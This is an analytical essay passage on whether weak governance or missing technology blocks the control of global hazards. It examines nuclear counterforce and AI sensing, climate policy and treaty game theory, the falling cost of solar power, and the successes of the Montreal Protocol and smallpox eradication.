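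Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this had already begun, as accurate missiles and better sensors made it harder for states to protect their forces by hiding or hardening them. AI fits their argument because it is good at tasks like searching huge numbers of radar images for a few trucks. Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, and software cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor.

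An attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 8 per cent, and on average two or three launchers survive to retaliate. Assuming independence may overstate the defender's chances, however, because one new type of sensor could expose every launcher at once. The defender can respond with decoys and more frequent movement, and AI could help to plan those too.

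There is little direct evidence on how all this would change the risk of war. In the forecasting study, the median participant would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on learning that missile submarines had become easier to detect. Many participants did expect an effect but disagreed about its direction, and the question covered neither AI nor mobile launchers. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation held workshops with nuclear and AI experts for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), and those experts also disagreed. Geist and Lohn concluded that what an adversary believes about AI may matter as much as what the technology can do. Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, but those tests concern the quality of advice to leaders rather than the survival of their weapons.

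If Geist and Lohn are right, tracking systems could do harm long before they work well. A government that merely suspects its launchers are visible can put them on higher alert, give local commanders authority to fire them, or build more. Many analysts attribute China's nuclear build-up partly to fear that American sensors, precise weapons and missile defences could disarm it. That build-up is now Washington's main reason for refusing limits that don't include China.

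## Climate change: known ways to cut emissions, too little used

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions involves nearly two hundred governments, whereas a limit on nuclear warheads needs the consent of two or three. Any government can start cutting emissions alone, though, and outsiders can measure the results in tonnes. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe this century at only about one in a thousand. But researchers have recorded its costs, policies and results in such detail that it is a better test of the argument that governance limits existential security than most graver hazards could be.

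The main evidence that affordable measures exist comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In *Mitigation of Climate Change* (2022), the IPCC estimated that options costing no more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide could at least halve the world's emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of that reduction would cost under $20 a tonne. The cheap options include solar and wind power, more efficient energy use, less deforestation, and stopping methane leaks from coal mines and gas wells.

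Emissions in 2019 were about 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting other gases by their warming effect, so half is roughly 30 billion. If 15 billion tonnes cost the full $20 each to cut and the other 15 billion the full $100, the rough upper limit is $1.8 trillion a year, a little under 2 per cent of world output. Governments could afford that, but a price per tonne leaves out the political difficulty of closing a mine in a town with no other large employer.

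### What governments have done since

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. These figures come from UNEP's latest annual report on how far governments' plans fall short of their goals, the summary of which is reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

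UNEP has concluded that the world will exceed 1.5°C of warming, the limit countries agreed to aim for in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Keeping the overshoot as small as possible would require emissions to fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent. That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes a year in 2035, or 6 billion for the goal of staying below 2°C.

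Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that warming would reach about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries met their pledges. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put the figure for the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, gives two reasons for the increase: the United States left the Paris Agreement, and researchers revised their figures for past emissions upwards. The second reason means that part of the increase is a correction to earlier estimates.

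Climate policies cut emissions where governments adopt them. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that policies for the electricity sector had cut emissions by 9 per cent on average, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Carbon taxes and emissions trading had cut them by 5 to 13 per cent. These cuts are well short of what UNEP's pathway requires, so governments would need much stronger versions of the same policies.

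### The collapse of the talks in Antalya

COP31, the UN's annual climate conference, met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 and ended without an overall agreement for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The draft text, the Antalya Pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and proposed that electricity meet 35 per cent of the world's final energy demand by 2035. The European Union, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to accept it because it did not name fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of Arab states led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit call to phase them out. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

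People close to the COP31 talks disagree about who wrecked them. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News (*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*) that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a report for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU's threat to walk out and add that many developing countries would have taken the pact despite its weak promises of money.

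On either account, this was mostly a clash of interests, not free riding. Saudi Arabia depends largely on oil exports and would be much poorer if the world stopped burning oil, so it has reason to oppose the goal itself. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya also tried to delay the next IPCC reports, which dozens of other countries want in time for a 2028 review of progress, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. More research would do little to persuade a government that wants the findings delayed.

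The United States did not attend. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and it will leave the 1992 treaty that underlies all UN climate talks on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *Trump abandona la Convención Climática*. The Senate had ratified that treaty with no votes against. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio explained the decision by calling the treaty and dozens of other international bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty. Trump calls climate change a hoax. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The government has also stopped sending the UN its emissions data, which has weakened verification.

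### Why a treaty attracts so few members

Even governments that accept the science and own no oil have a reason not to cut emissions. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage, spread across the world. A country that suffers a tenth of the damage gains $19 by avoiding a tonne. It has no selfish reason to pay for a measure that costs $60 a tonne, even though the world would gain about three times the cost.

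No higher authority can hold countries to a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore looked for treaties that enforce themselves, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple version of his model has N identical countries, each of which either acts or does not. Acting costs a country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. If k countries act, each of them gets bk − c, and each of the others gets bk. When b is smaller than c, no country will act by itself. But the members of a treaty decide together, and k members will act if the benefit to each, bk, is at least c. The number of members in the stable treaty is then c/b, rounded up to a whole number.

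Suppose there are 100 countries, and each one that cuts emissions gives every country a benefit of b = 1 at a cost to itself of c = 49.5. In a treaty with 50 members, each member gains 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other 49 would each lose 0.5 by continuing to cut, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. Each member is therefore better off staying. With 51 members, a country that left would get 50 instead of 1.5, because the remaining 50 would continue to cut. Membership therefore settles at 50.

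If the cost falls to 2.5, three members get 0.5 each. If one of them left, the other two would give up. A fourth country would stay out, because it gets 3 outside and would get only 1.5 by joining.

| Cost of acting (c) | Countries that act | Gain of each that acts | Gain of each outsider | Total gain | Total if all 100 acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 2,525 | 5,050 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 292.5 | 9,750 |
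| 0.9 | 100, without a treaty | 99.1 | none | 9,910 | 9,910 |

In this model, a twentyfold fall in the cost of acting, from 49.5 to 2.5, makes the outcome much worse. The treaty captures 3 per cent of the possible gain instead of half, and the total gain it achieves is less than an eighth of what it was. When acting is expensive, the treaty is worthwhile only with many members, so each of them knows that leaving would end it. Cheaper action removes that threat. Better technology solves the problem only when it brings the cost below what a country gains from its own effort, as it does at 0.9. Each country then benefits from acting whatever the others do.

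Barrett's result depends on strong assumptions. Real countries differ greatly, and China, which emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide, benefits far more from its own cuts than Belize does. Countries can also make partial cuts, and a treaty that requires little of its members can attract nearly all countries, as the Paris Agreement did with its voluntary pledges. The model also leaves out penalties, such as trade restrictions, that can hold a treaty together. Finally, it assumes that one country's actions don't change the cost of cutting emissions for others, which proved badly wrong for solar power.

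Some political scientists doubt that free riding is the main obstacle. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that governments seldom base their climate policies on what other countries do. Many went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it in 2001. Aklin and Mildenberger see the main conflict as domestic, between industries and voters who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. Nearly all other countries have stayed in the Paris Agreement after the latest American exit (*US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, The Brussels Times, 2026), which fits this view.

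The IPCC's cost estimates also support them. By the calculation above, a large country acting only in its own interest should already have taken up most of its options below about $19 a tonne, and certainly those that save money. Many of these options remain unused even in the largest economies. Free riding can explain why countries avoid expensive measures, but they probably neglect the cheap ones for domestic reasons, such as the coal industry's political influence or landlords' reluctance to pay for insulation when their tenants would get the lower bills.

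### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best evidence against the argument from governance, because a technology achieved what treaties had not. Our World in Data, a research website, puts the price of solar panels at about $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. By 2024 the price was roughly 10 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, 41 per cent less than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative.

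Energy policy researcher Gregory Nemet traces the history of solar power in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). Bell Laboratories in the United States made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and for years it was used mainly on satellites. Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s. Germany then created a mass market, which Chinese manufacturers used to bring the cost down.

In 2000 Germany passed a law that let anyone who installed solar panels sell the electricity to the grid at a fixed price for 20 years. The price started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for power at the time. With such a contract, a farmer could get a bank loan for the panels. Each year's new installations received a lower price than the previous year's, which kept pressure on manufacturers to cut costs. Electricity customers paid for the scheme through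 a surcharge on their bills. In 2010 Germany, which is about as sunny as southern Canada, installed more than two fifths of the world's new solar capacity.

German demand drew in Chinese firms. Shi Zhengrong, who had learned to make solar cells as a student in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with money from the city of Wuxi and sold most of his panels in Europe. Chinese state banks later lent heavily to the industry. When European governments cut their subsidies, the Chinese government set its own guaranteed price in 2011, which created a domestic market. China now has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of panel manufacturing.

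Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated how much of the fall in price these policies caused in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018). They divided the fall between 1980 and 2012 among engineering causes, such as more efficient cells, cheaper silicon and bigger factories, and then worked out what had brought about each one. They attributed about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, which worked mostly by giving firms a reason to do research and build large plants. Government research accounts for part of the rest. So governance produced most of this capability, but through the decisions of individual governments, without a world agreement.

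A small change to Barrett's model shows why that was enough. Solar panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made. Suppose clean power starts at a cost of 2.5 and gives each country a benefit of 1, as in the second row of the table. After four doublings the cost is 1.02, and after five it is 0.82, so every country gains by acting alone. If one or two countries pay for those five doublings, a 32-fold increase in the total, the others no longer face the dilemma, whatever the reason for the spending.

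Germany's reasons were largely domestic. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens wanted to replace nuclear power, and the law soon had defenders among the farmers, homeowners and manufacturers who earned money from it. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's account better than Barrett's, which implies that Germany would have waited for someone else to pay.

Batteries have a similar history, though climate policy played a smaller part in it. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021) found that the price of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 97 per cent since they came on the market in 1991. Early demand came from camcorders, laptops and phones, and subsidies for electric cars, above all in China, came later. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put the average price of a battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with well over $1,000 in 2010.

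Cheap solar panels now spread without much help from governments. No treaty required Pakistan to import them, but it imported about 17 gigawatts in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, mostly because families and factories were tired of expensive, unreliable grid electricity. Mail & Guardian reports that global solar capacity has grown seven times faster since 2015 than UNEP's scenarios projected that year.

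Cheap technology has also made some agreements easier. Governments at Antalya could not agree to mention fossil fuels, but more than 90 countries signed a voluntary pledge to use more electricity in place of fuels, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. Few people oppose a pledge to build more of something profitable, but many oppose closing existing coal plants and oil fields. Cheap solar has done less to bring about those closures, because an old plant that its owner has already paid for may cost less to run than a new solar farm costs to build. The world still uses a little more coal, oil and gas every year.

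How quickly renewable power gets built also depends on institutions. In 2023 the International Energy Agency counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects waiting for a grid connection, several times the renewable capacity the world added in a year. The developers had the technology, but they often lacked permits, power lines or an answer from the grid company.

### What is still technically hard

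Emissions from electricity are the easiest to cut. In its 2023 plan for reaching net zero emissions by 2050, the IEA estimated that about 35 per cent of the necessary cuts would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. The premise that people already know how to cut emissions therefore holds much better for the next decade than for the whole path to net zero.

Emissions from cement, steel and aviation are hard to cut. Heating limestone to make lime for cement releases carbon dioxide from the stone itself. This reaction produces about 60 per cent of the industry's emissions, so a kiln running on clean electricity would still release most of them. Plants can capture the gas and bury it, or use other ingredients, but both options are expensive or unproven at scale. Steelmakers mostly use coal to strip the oxygen out of iron ore. Hydrogen can do the same job, and a few companies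 have built plants that use it, but clean hydrogen costs much more than coal. Aircraft are hard to run on batteries because a kilogram of jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Synthetic fuel made from captured carbon would work in today's engines but would cost several times as much as jet fuel.

Carbon removal is the furthest from being ready. UNEP calculates that bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently, which is more than 4 billion tonnes a year over 75 years. The 2024 edition of *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an assessment by an international group of researchers, estimated that all the newer methods together, such as machines that filter the air, remove 1.3 million tonnes a year. They would have to grow more than three-thousandfold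 to reach the required rate. Forests absorb far more, but fires can release the carbon again.

Even excellent engineering might not make carbon removal spread the way solar power did. A solar panel can pay for itself because its owner can sell the electricity, so even someone who doesn't care about the climate has a reason to buy one. Removing carbon dioxide usually produces nothing to sell, and everyone shares the benefit of a cooler planet. On the earlier figures, a country that bears a tenth of the damage would pay for removal out of self-interest only if it cost less than $19 a tonne. Companies that filter carbon dioxide from the air today charge hundreds of dollars a tonne. Getting the cost down to $80 would be a remarkable engineering achievement, but countries would still need to agree on who pays.

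These technologies affect politics even before they work. The rejected Antalya text called for a huge expansion of carbon capture, and the EU complained that it implied capture could replace cuts in emissions, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Saudi Arabia's negotiator answered that climate change requires every solution. He has a point, since cement will probably need carbon capture. But the technology always seems to be ten years away, and a government that wants to keep selling oil can use the promise of it to put off cutting emissions.

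### What AI might contribute

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a conference on AI and energy in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He added that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". So Schmidt accepts that governance is failing and hopes that capability will solve the problem despite this. Solar power shows that this can happen, and two groups have since estimated how much AI could help by 2035.

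The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) covers existing applications, such as software that forecasts wind and sunshine, tunes industrial processes, finds gas leaks or runs the heating in large buildings. If companies adopted them widely, energy-related emissions in 2035 would be about 5 per cent lower, or some 1.4 billion tonnes. The IEA says nothing now under way would ensure such wide adoption, without which the overall effect could be marginal. It names missing data, lack of skills, poor digital infrastructure and regulation among the obstacles.

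A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, but grid operators often apply one cautious limit all the time. The IEA estimates that sensors and AI could free up as much as 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines. But in many places, regulators let grid companies earn a return on what they spend on building, so a company makes more money from a new line than from software that makes the line unnecessary. The software isn't worth buying for these companies until regulators change that rule.

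In *Green and intelligent*, Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues (2025) give a much higher estimate: AI could save between 3.2 and 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three areas, which are electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger cars. Electricity contributes 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly because AI would help grids get up to 20 per cent more out of wind and solar plants. Meat and dairy contribute 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes, assuming AI helps companies make plant-based and other substitutes good and cheap enough for many more people to buy. That assumption accounts for nearly all the difference between the low and high totals. Stern and his colleagues also say that governments will have to steer AI towards these uses, since markets alone won't.

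The savings estimated by the IEA would close about 9 per cent of UNEP's gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035, and those estimated by Stern would close between 20 and 34 per cent. The true shares may be smaller, because countries' pledges may already count on some of these savings. Either amount would be worth having, but neither comes close to solving the problem by itself, and both depend on a kind of adoption that cheaper and simpler measures have not achieved.

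AI also uses electricity. The IEA estimates that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected in April 2025 that they would use about 945 by 2030. The increase is large, but solar generation grew by almost as much in 2024 alone. The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to rise from 180 million tonnes a year to 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows faster. Both figures are well below the savings it thinks possible. Stern and his co-authors allow for up to 1.6 billion tonnes, half their lower estimate of the savings. The emissions will come whether or not anyone makes the savings, because companies are already building the data centres.

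Schmidt could fairly object that he was betting on what future AI will discover, which these figures don't measure. The IEA counted only existing applications, and Stern's three areas leave out steel, cement and aviation, where a discovery would help most. A cement that cost no more than ordinary cement and released no carbon dioxide would spread without a treaty, as solar panels did.

But the history of solar power suggests that discovery would be only part of the work. Nearly half a century passed between the first practical cell and the German law, and most of the later fall in price came from a growing market that governments had paid to create. AI might shorten this process by improving factories as well as inventing materials. Still, the first plants to make a new cement would probably produce it at a loss, and some government would have to pay the extra cost until it fell, as Germany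 did with solar power.

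## The ozone layer and smallpox: two hazards brought under control

By 1981 chemical companies had mostly stopped looking for replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, spray deodorant and plastic foam. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that the companies knew of promising candidates but expected them to cost two to five times as much, and no government seemed about to make anyone pay the difference. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFCs, and within a decade CFC production and use had fallen by more than 80 per cent. The treaty gave the substitutes their first mass market, as a German law did for solar power.

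Smallpox came under control in a different order. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed about two million people in 1967. Ten years later it had stopped spreading.

### From the first warning to the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. The gases are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it is eventually released after each reaction and can react with another. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and probably harms crops and fisheries.

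The United States, Canada and a few European countries soon banned CFC spray cans. The bans cost almost nothing, since a pump spray does the same job. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on other uses in 1980, industry blocked it.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "hole". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists clear scientific consensus among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success. There was a consensus that CFCs were dangerous, but governments signed the protocol six months before scientists established, in March 1988, that CFCs had caused the hole.

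The agreement also owed something to luck. According to Dugoua, who draws on the memoir of the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, the outcome stayed uncertain until the last minute. Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, overruled his own administration to approve the treaty. Britain, the main European opponent, had just finished its term in the presidency of the European Community, leaving Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the Community's negotiators.

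Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls on CFCs in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). In their simulation, CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year, and two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

### How the treaty changed incentives

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. It also restricted trade in goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and threatened to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as microchips cleaned with a CFC solvent.

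In Barrett's treaty model, a country outside the treaty gains from each new member, but a trade penalty can reverse this. Suppose staying out saves a country $50 million a year, while each member that closes its market costs the country's exporters $2 million. With 10 members, the country loses $20 million in trade and stays out. With more than 25, it does better by joining, which raises the cost to every country still outside. The ozone treaty's members also had a selfish reason to enforce the penalty, since without it CFC factories could have moved abroad. Nearly every country joined, so members seldom had to use it.

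A penalty alone might not have won over China and India, which had hardly any responsibility for the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of converting factories. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

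The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. Members agreed to a complete ban in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The decision binds every member without a new ratification, a power that no majority at a UN climate conference has.

### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

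Many people believe the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were ready. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch to them. If he is right, technology made the treaty possible. Benedick claimed the opposite, that the treaty pushed companies to do what they had thought impossible, but his evidence was a few press articles.

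Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting how many US patents and scientific articles mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. These counts might have risen after 1987 only because chemists were publishing and patenting more overall, so she compared the 14 with other industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison chemicals' counts after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' counts.

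The counts were low and flat before 1987 and then climbed steeply. By this method, the treaty raised patents on the substitutes by about 400 per cent over their earlier level and articles by about 500 per cent. The rise became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. She also used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of the comparison chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' history before the treaty. This gave smaller increases of about 135 per cent for patents and 180 per cent for articles. Both methods show an increase, but its size is quite uncertain.

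Patents on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty rather than jumping in the first year or so, which suggests that firms had not invented them earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable. Patents also rose about as much for substitutes that never appeared in consumer products, so it is less likely that the increase came from customers turning against CFCs in alarm over the ozone hole.

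The study cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in the late 1980s, especially the discovery that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Twelve of the 14 molecules also come from a December 1988 report, when firms had already settled on the most promising ones, so the list may favour chemicals that were about to attract research anyway. Still, I expect neither problem to account for an increase this large.

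The rival account is partly right. Chemists had known the candidate molecules since the 1930s, and factories already made two of them. However, one was too toxic for many uses and the other did not suit existing refrigerators. Companies could also make large early cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs and wasting less. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder, because engineers had to test new molecules for safety, learn to make them in bulk and redesign equipment around them.

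The main producers had little to lose. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the replacements at a higher price. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, the EPA put the benefits at $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost.

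Cheap early cuts and a strong national interest help explain why governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the research that followed helps explain how they could agree on a complete ban soon afterwards. Dugoua describes a series of agreements in which each binding step forced firms to innovate, which lowered the cost of the next step.

### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that someone was making it again. The amount M in the atmosphere changes each year by the emissions E minus the amount that sunlight destroys, which is M divided by the gas's average lifetime τ of roughly 50 years:

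E = dM/dt + M/τ.

Scientists measure the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere directly, so they can calculate emissions without relying on anyone's reports. After 2012 the decline in that amount slowed by about half, which implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but it was unlikely to suddenly start leaking so much faster. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

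The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and weather models that traced the air back to its origin. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, by their estimate. The increase from eastern China explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, but there were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

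China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 its emissions had returned to their earlier level. Better measurement worked because Beijing was willing to keep the agreement and could comply by enforcing its own law against small firms. The dispute over China's alleged nuclear test is much harder to settle because the government itself is accused and inspectors have no right to visit.

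The technology for monitoring stations has existed for decades, but members of the protocol have not closed the gaps in monitoring. At Kigali they discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries or on measures against illegal trade. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still do not match what scientists find in the air. The existing network is also shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warns that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

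### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but the gases already in the air will last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already included in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

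One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. In 2026, an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole kept the air cold and isolated, and the hole reached about 27 million square kilometres. Newman estimates that it would have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

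Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as substitutes, do not deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat, so in 2016 members extended the treaty to cover them through the Kigali Amendment. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### Why smallpox outlasted its vaccine

Europe and North America had eliminated smallpox by the early 1950s with vaccines similar to Jenner's. In hot countries, liquid vaccine spoiled within days unless kept cold, and many villages had no refrigerators or nurses.

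Two inventions made these shortages matter much less. In the early 1950s Leslie Collier, at the Lister Institute in London, developed a reliable way to freeze-dry the vaccine in bulk. The World Health Organization (WHO) later required that the freeze-dried vaccine stay potent for four weeks at 37°C. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin of the American company Wyeth designed the bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between its two prongs. A vaccinator dips the needle in the vaccine and pricks the skin about 15 times. The needle needed only about a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a villager could learn to use it in minutes. Capability partly replaced governance, since even a much weaker health service could now vaccinate people well.

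Mass vaccination still missed too many people. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, more than four fifths of people must be immune before the disease dies out, and crowded districts can fall well below that level even when the national average meets it. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege and his colleagues did not have enough vaccine for everyone. They used missionaries' radios to find cases, then vaccinated the patients' contacts and the surrounding villages. The outbreaks stopped although fewer than half the people in the region had received the vaccine.

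This method, surveillance and containment, relied on the biology of smallpox. Patients had an unmistakable rash and rarely infected anyone before they fell ill. Vaccinating people up to about four days after exposure could still protect them, and no animal carried the virus. But the method also took a lot of organisation. More than 100,000 health workers searched houses across India for cases.

### How rivals came to cooperate

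At a 1958 meeting of WHO's member states in Minneapolis, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home, but travellers kept bringing it back. The member states accepted the proposal, and the Soviet Union began to donate vaccine, but WHO provided little money because the United States preferred a campaign against malaria.

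American policy changed in 1965, when Lyndon Johnson agreed to support a programme in West and Central Africa. The following year WHO's members voted, by a margin of two, for a larger global campaign with an annual budget of about $2.4 million. An American, Donald Henderson, ran it from 1967, and the Soviet Union eventually gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine. Neither superpower had to trust the other much, because neither could gain a military advantage by cheating on a vaccination campaign, and each could see whether the other's vaccine and staff arrived.

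The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and survived. WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. In *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), Frank Fenner, Henderson and colleagues put the cost of eradication from 1967 at about $300 million, and the affected countries paid two thirds of it. They estimated that the world saves more than $1 billion a year because it no longer has to vaccinate or treat people.

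It is hard to say which factor made smallpox eradication succeed. Good freeze-dried vaccine existed throughout the underfunded campaign of 1959 to 1966, which suggests that technology alone was not enough. But in 1967 money, better needles and a better strategy all arrived at roughly the same time. Most likely, the inventions made the campaign cheap enough for governments with only a mild interest in it to fund.

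### Protection that depends on the least able country

Eradication fails if a single country fails, since the virus can spread from there to everyone else. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett calls goods of this kind "weakest link" goods. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967. If each had a 95 per cent chance of eliminating it, independently of the rest, the chance that all would succeed would have been 0.95³¹, or about 20 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance each, it would have been about 73 per cent.

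Free riding is less tempting in disease eradication than in climate policy, because a country that leaves the work to others keeps the disease and prevents its eradication. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for the work in poor ones. But money cannot always supply what the weakest country lacks. The last natural outbreaks of smallpox, for example, were in the Horn of Africa while Ethiopia and Somalia were at war.

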